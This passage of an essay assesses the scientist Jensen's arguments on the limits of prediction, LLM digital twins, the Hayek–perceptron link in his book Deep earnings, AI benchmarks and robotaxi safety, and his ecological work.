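Jensen supports his argument with published tests of prediction. He told CNRS News that models of economic growth are barely more reliable than the naive forecast that next year's growth will equal this year's. His source is *Quelques constats sur les prévisions conjoncturelles de la croissance française* (2012), in which Jobert and Persyn studied forecasts for France in the first decade of the century. For quarterly growth, the average of the forecasts collected by the firm Consensus Economics was more accurate than a naive forecast that repeated the last known growth rate. Forecasts by Insee, the French statistics institute, were more accurate still. On average, forecasters were too optimistic. Jensen's summary omits Insee's better record and applies to annual growth a comparison that Jobert and Persyn made for quarterly growth.

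A later evaluation by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) shows how much depends on the horizon. Celasun, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Growth Forecasts*, compared the IMF's forecasts for 2004–17 with a different naive forecast, the average of each country's past growth. Their measure is the ratio

U = (sum of the IMF's squared errors) / (sum of the naive forecast's squared errors)

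If the IMF is wrong by 1 percentage point every year and the average by 2, U is 0.25. When U is above 1, the average is the better forecast. For forecasts of the current year, U was below about 0.6 in spring and 0.4 in autumn for three-quarters of economies, partly because the IMF already had data for some of the year. When the IMF forecast the following year's growth in spring, U exceeded 1 for about a quarter of all economies and about half of the advanced ones. For forecasts three to five years ahead, the average did better for close to half of all economies. These results exclude 2009, when the financial crisis caused especially large errors. Jensen's claim is therefore wrong for the current year, but close to the truth for advanced economies more than a year ahead.

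His second test concerns Twitter. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, a study co-written by the sociologist Duncan Watts, tried to predict how often users would retweet a message, using only what was known before it was sent. They had 852 million tweets by 51 million users from February 2015. They trained their models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last. Their measure was R², the share of the variation in retweets that a model explains:

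| Information used | R² |
|---|---|
| Content of the message, even with its past success | below 0.05 |
| Basic facts about the user, such as number of followers | about 0.2 |
| The same, plus the user's past success | 0.42 |
| The same, for tweets with complete information | 0.48 |

Jensen reports correctly that the model explained 20% of the variation and that adding the user's past success doubled this. His slides wrongly describe the data as all tweets in English, when Martin and colleagues kept only tweets with links to 100 popular English-language sites. Jensen concludes that the model does no better than "tomorrow = today", and past success alone did perform almost as well as all the information together. But a user's average over the previous 200 tweets is a fairly stable characteristic, and it explained nearly half the variation. Jensen could reply that this average describes the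 user's audience rather than anything inside the user.

Martin and colleagues attribute much of the remaining variation to chance, although they accept that better data or methods might reduce it. To test this, they simulated messages spreading through a network of seven million users about which they knew everything. Their predictions could then be much more accurate, but they got worse when messages varied in appeal or when the estimate of that appeal was slightly wrong. They also cite an earlier Twitter study whose model explained only a third of the variation between individual messages but predicted the averages almost perfectly, so Quételet's idea held for the averages.

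On crime, Jensen cites a 2018 experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid. As described in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020), 400 people recruited online each read 50 short descriptions of real defendants and guessed who would commit another crime within two years. They were right 62% of the time, against 65% for COMPAS, an algorithm used in the US justice system. Jensen told CNRS News that algorithms did no better than human intuition, which was itself scarcely better than chance. That is a little harsh, since 48% of the defendants in the dataset were rearrested, so answering "no" every time would have been right 52% of the time.

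Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment and got almost the same result, 64% against 65%. Dressel and Farid's participants had learned after each answer whether they were right, which judges rarely do, so Lin and colleagues also tested people without this feedback. In data on violent crime, where only 11% of defendants were rearrested, COMPAS was right 89% of the time, while people scored 83% with feedback and 60% without it. But COMPAS did no better than a forecast that nobody would reoffend, which would also be right 89% of the time.

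Ranking people by risk is a better test. Using another dataset with fuller descriptions, Lin and colleagues measured what share of the offenders who returned to prison were in the half rated most likely to do so. The share was 58% when participants rated the offenders without feedback, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. It was 74% for a standard assessment tool and 80% for the researchers' own statistical model. Jensen's summary was fair to the 2018 experiment, but it does not hold in these more realistic conditions.

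These studies measure how well prediction works, but none isolates reflexivity as the reason it fails. They therefore support Jensen's caution about forecasts more directly than his explanation of why forecasts fail.

### Simulating people with language models

Large language models have since provided a harder test of his claim that people lack stable characteristics. Researchers create what they call a digital twin by giving a model a long record of one person's answers, then asking it to answer new questions as that person would.

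*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports results for Twin-2K-500, a dataset with more than 500 answers from each of about 2000 Americans. The twins' answers were 71.7% accurate, about 88% of the score people achieved when they answered the same questions again. People's own score was therefore about 82%, which suggests that their answers were fairly stable, whereas Jensen told CNRS News that people may do one thing one day and the opposite the next.

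Much of a twin's accuracy, however, comes from general knowledge about people. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites an experiment by J. S. Park and colleagues in which twins built from interviews matched people's answers to a general social survey 83% as well as people matched their own. Twins built only from basic demographic facts reached 74%. In economic games, Park and colleagues' twins reached only 66%.

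A twin can also score well just by giving popular answers, without telling one person from another. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) therefore compared people with each other on each question. Detailed personal information helped, but the correlation between twins and their originals was only about as strong as that between height and intelligence. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar problem in personality questionnaires, where many models stayed close to the population average. The most convincing exception was GPT-4, a model from 2023, so these results may understate what newer models can do.

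Jensen's argument depends most on whether such methods work in unfamiliar situations. His book describes an image-recognition program that detected curtains by looking for a bed, because most of the bedrooms in its pictures had both. Digital twins have passed some tests in unfamiliar situations. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), a system predicted new people's choices about new products, but only within a single pricing task. The Twin-2K-500 twins reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects researchers looked for.

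The strongest evidence for wider reach comes from Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025. They further trained Llama 3.1, an existing language model, on a large collection of psychology experiments written as text. As *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) explains, Centaur receives an experiment's instructions and predicts the next response, then adds each result to the text before predicting again. It improved predictions for people who were not in its training data and for new experiments.

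Critics mostly dispute what this success means. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur could fit almost any data with statistical regularities, including data that no human produced, and so models behaviour without explaining cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also raises theoretical objections but accepts that Centaur predicts behaviour remarkably well. These objections do little to support Jensen, because he claims that social behaviour is hard to predict, whatever the mechanism.

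A better reply for Jensen is that an experiment with written instructions and a few permitted responses is already a controlled setting, much like Galileo's inclined plane. Centaur is good evidence that people behave in regular ways in such settings, including some new ones. But predicting a participant's next choice is much easier than predicting how millions of people will influence each other, or what they will do once they learn of the prediction.

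### What numbers are good for

Jensen wants to keep using models and figures. He still values Schelling's model as a corrective to intuition. Statistics can also reveal what nobody could observe directly, such as the number of deaths caused by fine particles in the air. How researchers collect data matters more than how much they collect. In 1936 the *Literary Digest* surveyed two million readers and predicted the wrong winner of the US presidential election. George Gallup's firm polled one-twentieth as many people, chosen to be more representative, and predicted Franklin Roosevelt's victory.

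Indicators can even make decisions more democratic. Jensen told CNRS News that they came into use when society no longer trusted experts, who can decide as they like if they never have to state a figure. His example is the airport planned from 1963 at Notre-Dame-des-Landes, near Nantes. A consultancy estimated its benefit at €900 million using highly questionable data. Because the calculation was public, people could debate it, and a second expert study contradicted it. France abandoned the project in 2018 for several reasons, including environmental protests, so the case doesn't show that challenging the figure decided the outcome. Jensen judges an indicator by whether it enriches human discussion or replaces it, as GDP growth does when it becomes the only aim of economic policy.

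### The English book and the reviews

In 2021 Springer published Jensen's *Your Life in Numbers*, a non-technical book of 114 pages; the French book has 314. It covers many of the same topics, starting with simple models and moving on to epidemics, climate and city planning. An undated outline, *Wider than the Sky*, seems to be an intermediate step between the two books. It keeps the French book's six parts almost unchanged and includes a shortened translation of its first chapter. *Your Life in Numbers* is therefore probably a condensed reworking of the French book, with some new examples, such as the world chess championship.

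The French book received favourable reviews, though not from specialists in social modelling. Startup-Book praised its subtle analysis and hoped for a translation. The neuroscientist Yehezkel Ben-Ari's blog, Le Blog de Benari, admired how it uses everyday examples to connect apparently unrelated problems. But the blog overstated the evidence by calling economists' forecasts "invariably false and too optimistic"; Celasun and colleagues found little bias in the IMF's short-term forecasts. F. A. Mala published a two-page review of the English book in *The Mathematical Intelligencer* in 2023.

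## The 2021 book on neural networks and neoliberalism

Jensen published another book, *Deep earnings*, with C&F éditions in April 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The 96-page book is in French and is about artificial intelligence. Its title is a pun on "deep learning", the training of neural networks with many layers of artificial neurons. The subtitle means "Neoliberalism at the heart of neural networks".

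To understand these networks, Jensen went back to the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 article on the perceptron, the first neural network able to learn. He was astonished that Rosenblatt cited Friedrich Hayek as a major source of inspiration. Jensen knew Hayek as an economist who opposed any interference with markets and won the Nobel prize in 1974. Hayek had also told a Chilean newspaper that he preferred a liberal dictator to a democratic government without liberalism, which Jensen reads as a justification of Pinochet's coup. Jensen wanted to know whether the citation was a historical accident or a sign that markets and neural networks rest on the same idea.

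### How a perceptron learns

Jensen explains the perceptron with a picture of two squares, one above the other. Input neuron *a* represents the top square and input neuron *b* the bottom one. Each has the value 1 if its square is black and 0 if it is white. The network multiplies each value by an "influence", which engineers now call a weight, and adds the results. If the total is at least 1, the output neuron fires and the answer is 1. Otherwise it is 0.

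Suppose the network has to learn "or", so that the output fires when at least one square is black. Nobody sets the influences by hand. After each answer the network corrects them by the rule

change in influence = −error × value of the input neuron

where the error is the observed answer minus the expected one. Both influences start at 0:

| Black squares | Total | Answer | Expected | Error | New influences of *a* and *b* |
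|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 and 1 |
| Top | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 and 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 1 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 and 1 |

Two mistakes are enough. The rule changes a neuron's influence only when the neuron was active and the answer was wrong.

The same network can compute "and" if both influences are 2/3, since one black square then gives a total of 2/3 and two give 4/3. But the rule as Jensen writes it cannot reach these values, because it changes the influences by whole numbers. Halving each correction solves this, because after one mistake on two black squares both influences are 1/2, which also works.

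For "exclusive or", the output should fire if exactly one square is black. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved in 1969 that Rosenblatt's perceptron cannot learn to do this, and the proof for two squares is short. The output must fire for the top square alone and for the bottom square alone, so the influences of *a* and *b* must each be at least 1. Their sum is then at least 2, but it must be below 1 if the output is not to fire for two black squares. No pair of numbers meets all these conditions, so the learning rule keeps repeating the same cycle. It reaches 1 and 1, gets two black squares wrong, and returns both influences to 0.

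An extra neuron between the inputs and the output removes the obstacle. If it fires only when both squares are black, and has an influence of −2 on the output, the total is 1 for one black square and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 for two. *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning* (2024) recounts that researchers found a way to train such intermediate neurons in the 1980s. The method, backpropagation, works out how much each influence in every layer contributed to the error. By 1989 Yann LeCun had shown that networks could read handwritten postcodes. Jensen stresses that this kind of learning takes many examples. LeCun used 9298 digits, and the later ImageNet collection has 14 million images, which people sorted by hand.

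### Hayek's theory of the brain

Rosenblatt cited Hayek for his psychology. In *The Sensory Order* (1952), which never alludes to economics, Hayek described how the brain maps the stable relations it encounters. Jensen gives an example in his CNRS slides for the French association for artificial intelligence. When a knife cuts someone, the brain registers the cut and the pain together. The connections between the neurons active at that moment grow stronger, and the person avoids the next cut.

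This suited Rosenblatt, who doubted that the brain stores coded images and compares each new sight with all of them. Brains differ too much in their wiring to work like a precisely built computer, and nobody chooses their connections. He preferred a largely random network that experience would organise.

The publisher presents Hayek as the major source of Rosenblatt's inspiration, whereas Jensen, in his introduction, presents him only as a major source. Rosenblatt's 1958 paper, *The Perceptron*, supports Jensen's more careful version. Rosenblatt wrote that the "most suggestive work" for his theory was "that of Hebb and Hayek", referring to the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb. He based the perceptron on a position that he attributed to these two and to Uttley and Ashby. He also found the writers on the biological brain "far from rigorous" and took their work as suggestions of what to look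 for. He did not take the learning rule from them in the form Jensen gives. In the systems he compared in 1958, active cells gained strength without any calculation of an error, and error correction came in his later work.

Pasquinelli (2021) studies the same link in *How to Make a Class*, an article published two months after Jensen's book. He calls Hayek's *The Sensory Order* the first systematic treatise on connectionism, the theory that intelligence lies in the connections of a network. He argues that Hayek used this theory to support an ideological view of the market, and he reconstructs Hayek's reasoning backwards, from the economics to the psychology. Jensen's slides include Hayek's remark that concern with social theory had forced him to re-examine his ideas on psychology, which fits this reading.

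Halpern (2025) focuses more on finance in *Models, Markets, and Artificial Intelligence*. She connects Hayek and Rosenblatt with the automation of stock exchanges and the 1973 Black-Scholes formula for pricing options, and sees in all of them a belief that networks can decide better than individuals. Some of her links are too direct. She traces Hayek's idea to Hebb's 1949 book, but Hayek says in the preface to *The Sensory Order* that his theory began in a paper he drafted as a student in 1920. She also says Rosenblatt attributed his theory of "statistical separability" to Hebb and Hayek, but he cited his own earlier report for that theory. Jensen's narrower claim, that Hayek's picture of the brain helped to inspire the perceptron, is better supported.

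### From the brain to the market

Jensen then reconstructs the step that *The Sensory Order* leaves out. Since people have different experiences, their mental maps are similar but never identical. Much of what they know consists of connections they cannot put into words, and some of it is unconscious. A central planner would need this knowledge in explicit form and so can never collect it. Hayek concluded that people should submit to the market, an order that had grown by itself and that nobody fully understands.

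Prices make this order work. A baker does not need to know why wheat has become scarce, only that it costs more. In Jensen's comparison, the prices around an economic agent form a "bubble" that leads the agent to act in a way that supposedly benefits the system. A neuron in a trained network sits in a similar bubble, made up of the neurons connected to it and their weights. Both prices and weights emerge from a process, and nobody sets them one by one.

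Jensen thinks Hayek was right about how difficult it is to specify everything in advance. A programmer who defines a cat by its four legs, tail and whiskers will miss a cat that has lost its whiskers, but a network trained on many pictures can recognise it without a definition. Planners make the same mistake as the programmer when they assume they can list everyone's preferences, costs and opportunities, and so do economists whose equations describe a world that is already known. In his CNRS slides for a 2022 talk, Jensen calls Hayek's argument a very good critique of planning and of standard economics, and says that it also applies to AI.

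Jensen does not accept that markets are therefore the answer. Hayek maintained that they are better than "any deliberate social construction", but Jensen thinks he never proved this and could not have. To prove that a market makes the best use of private knowledge, an economist would have to write that knowledge down, and then nobody would need the market. Hayek also argued that market rules had survived because the groups that followed them prospered. Jensen replies that evolution is not progress, and that it has produced a huge variety of living things rather than a single solution.

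In his Nobel lecture, Hayek advised reformers to act like gardeners, who provide the right conditions for growth, rather than craftsmen, who shape the result. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos uses almost the same image for machine learning. Jensen also objects that Hayek assumes one environment, the market, is right for every plant in every soil.

The comparison between prices and weights also has limits. A network usually learns first and is then used with fixed weights, whereas prices keep changing. Its inputs, such as photographs, come from outside, but prices depend on the wishes of the people they influence. Prices also reflect economic power and leave out damage to the environment. Above all, a society has no agreed measure of error, while engineers train a network to reduce an error they have defined in advance, which makes the network resemble a planned economy as much as a market.

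Computer scientists have made the analogy more exact. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) develops a formal link between markets and backpropagation. It also describes earlier programs, including the "Hayek Machine", in which agents bid for the right to act. Later researchers gave such a program a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so that no agent gains by misstating what something is worth to it. The researchers proved that a stable state of this market produces the best overall behaviour. Their proof applies to a task with defined states and rewards, so it does not establish Hayek's claim about society. It does show that a market can be efficient once somebody has specified the goal, and Jensen himself points out that people design auctions for particular purposes.

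Jensen's political objection is that Hayek lets individuals use their own knowledge within society but does not let them use knowledge about society to change its rules. Jensen calls this "artificial ignorance", a term he borrows from the historian Philip Mirowski. People become like neurons, free to react to their surroundings but with no say in the purpose of the whole.

### Does the origin matter?

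None of this makes neural networks neoliberal. Rosenblatt borrowed a theory of learning that people can accept even if they reject Hayek's economics. Modern networks also differ greatly from the perceptron. *The New Associationism* (2026) attributes the successes of deep learning to many-layered networks trained with backpropagation, usually in specific forms such as transformers, rather than to neural networks in general. Hayek contributed to none of these developments.

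Even the link between Hayek's own theory and his politics is disputed. Santa Fe Institute's *Hayek's market algorithm is not the road to laissez faire* (2017) reports on three authors who admire his account of a constantly adapting economy but argue that it need not imply a policy of leaving markets alone. Jensen's position is close to theirs. If Hayek's theory of markets does not imply laissez-faire, a learning algorithm he helped to inspire can hardly do so.

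Jensen partly concedes this. He ends his slides for the AI association by asserting a conceptual link between AI and liberalism, but puts a question mark after the political one. His political examples count against such a link, since they show AI serving a centralised state, as in China's social credit system, or governments that use the ecological transition to justify control. The subtitle of his book is therefore stronger than his argument. He does establish that networks and markets address the same problem, how to act in a world too complex to describe in advance, and this similarity does not depend on Rosenblatt's having read Hayek.

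### Three settings

How well a network copes with complexity depends, for Jensen, on how much the world around it varies. He recommends judging any predictive tool by its fit with its object, since nobody cuts bread with scissors. He distinguishes the stabilised world of the laboratory, a "framed" world with stable rules or limits, and the ordinary world, which he calls "palpitating". His slides give each a political counterpart:

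| Setting | Best tool | Jensen's example | Political counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Equations and explicit rules | A zero printed by a computer | Planning |
| Framed world | Neural networks | A handwritten zero | Markets |
| Ordinary world | Human intuition | "The digit that looks like the moon" | The "radical liberalism" of John Dewey |

Dewey, an American philosopher, stands here for a society that experiments as it goes along instead of fixing its objective beforehand.

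Jensen's main example of a framed world is chess. Earlier programs such as Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, judged positions with a human-written formula that counted pieces and assessed the king's safety. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules. Its network estimated the chance of winning from each position and the probability of playing each move. AlphaZero played several hundred thousand games against itself, almost at random at first. It adjusted the network's weights to favour the moves that had led to victory, then repeated the process with the improved network. It later beat Stockfish, then the best chess program.

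Kasparov thought that AlphaZero's bold style reflected the truth about chess, because no programmer had passed on any prejudices to it. Jensen proposes checking this by training many AlphaZeros with different architectures and seeing whether they all play alike.

He expected networks to fail outside such settings. In his slides he says they only reproduce the past, and that tiny, deliberate changes to an image can fool them. He also quotes François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, who told *Nature* in 2019 that there was no fix for the fundamental brittleness of deep networks.

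### The evidence in 2026

The moon example no longer works, because a language model can take the sentence as input and name the zero. The comparison was never quite fair, since a network built to read postcodes could not take in a sentence, but Jensen meant it to show something only people could do. *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning* also credits deep networks with generalising beyond the kind of data they trained on, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they merely reproduce the past.

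ARC-AGI-3 is a more demanding test, and an apt one because Chollet co-founded ARC Prize, the organisation that produced it. It puts a model into small, unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, so the model must discover both the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every environment and the leading models scored below 1%. Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, while Mowshowitz gives 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

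The gap between 100% and 70.3% shows that performance still depends on how engineers set up the model, as Jensen said of networks in general. But even the lower score is far above what a system confined to its past could achieve. Jensen's best defence is that each environment, however unfamiliar, has fixed rules and a definite solution, and so is framed in his sense. If so, the result overturns his claim about novelty but leaves open his claim about the ordinary world.

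Driverless cars come closer to testing the latter. Jensen listed automated driving among the fields where networks had made great progress, and expected them to drive our cars soon. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (*Fortune*, November 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. City traffic is full of people who do unexpected things, so Jensen's boundary was much too narrow if it excluded driving in it.

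In the same month, however, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several drove into a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says there were no injuries or collisions, paused its driverless freeway rides across the country but continued to run in cities. A human driver would normally understand at once why police cars were blocking the road. Jensen had this kind of failure in mind, where a situation makes sense only to someone who understands what other people are doing. But the injury figures show that a system can fail in this way and still be safer overall than the people it replaces. Whether human intuition is the better tool therefore depends on how often the strange cases occur and how much harm the mistakes do, as well as on variability.

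### Ecology and planning

By the time *Deep earnings* appeared, Jensen was spending much of his effort on ecology. *La science des questions simples* (Grumbach and Jensen, 2019) announced the Fabrique des Questions Simples ("Simple Questions Workshop"), a group of researchers in Lyon who wanted to devote part of their work to questions from outside science. One such question, simple to ask but hard to answer, is how to transform societies so that they can adapt to a changing climate. Grumbach and Jensen contrasted this question with the subjects of their own doctoral theses, one of which concerned thermal metastability in hydrogenated amorphous silicon.

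Jensen had directed a complex systems institute for eight years, but in the article he and Grumbach no longer thought the complex systems approach adequate for the ecological emergency. They said it still tries to simplify systems through mathematics so that experts can control them from laboratories and centres of power. They wanted a science that helps people live with systems they cannot fully control, and that lets every citizen concerned propose questions and object to answers. Their first projects were to examine how societies withstand shocks and what part digital technology plays in adapting to environmental change.

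Jensen and his colleague Freddy Bouchet launched an ecological transition group at ENS de Lyon in 2019, and in September 2022 the school appointed Jensen transition manager for 18 months. He told ENS de Lyon that he wanted to cut its carbon emissions and ensure that all students left with a sharp awareness of the changes under way and the tools to face them. ASTP calls the post environmental officer.

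Jensen returned to planning in his 2022 talk. Controlling emissions makes societies harder to steer, and he asked whether digital tools could help plan and coordinate them, since these tools can draw on rich data while markets use only prices. He insisted that the lack of a shared political project to deal with inequality and ecological disaster was a bigger obstacle than technology.

This proposal is hard to reconcile with his praise for Hayek. Knowledge that people cannot express may never enter a database, however much data planners collect. Jensen could answer with his own example of the cat. A network can learn regularities from pictures that nobody can state as rules, so planners might learn from what people do without asking them to explain it. But planners could infer little from records of behaviour about what people would want under different conditions, and somebody would still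 have to choose the objective. Jensen offered the proposal as a bet and did not describe how such a system would work.

By March 2023, Jensen was asking what research itself should give up. In *Quelles sciences fondamentales pour l'Anthropocène?*, Jensen (2023) compared the CNRS's emissions of 14 tonnes of CO₂ a year per employee with a figure of 2 tonnes per inhabitant, and asked whether public service could justify the difference. He argued that modern science grew up with industrial machinery and produces the kind of stable, transferable knowledge that industry needs. He suggested that researchers might learn to live alongside the wild tiger instead of taming it. One of his models was a group of French farmer-bakers who had built a whole supply chain, from seed to customer, using their own knowledge of traditional wheats, shared low-tech tools and discussions with academic researchers.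 He presented these ideas as leads for discussion that he had "not yet digested".
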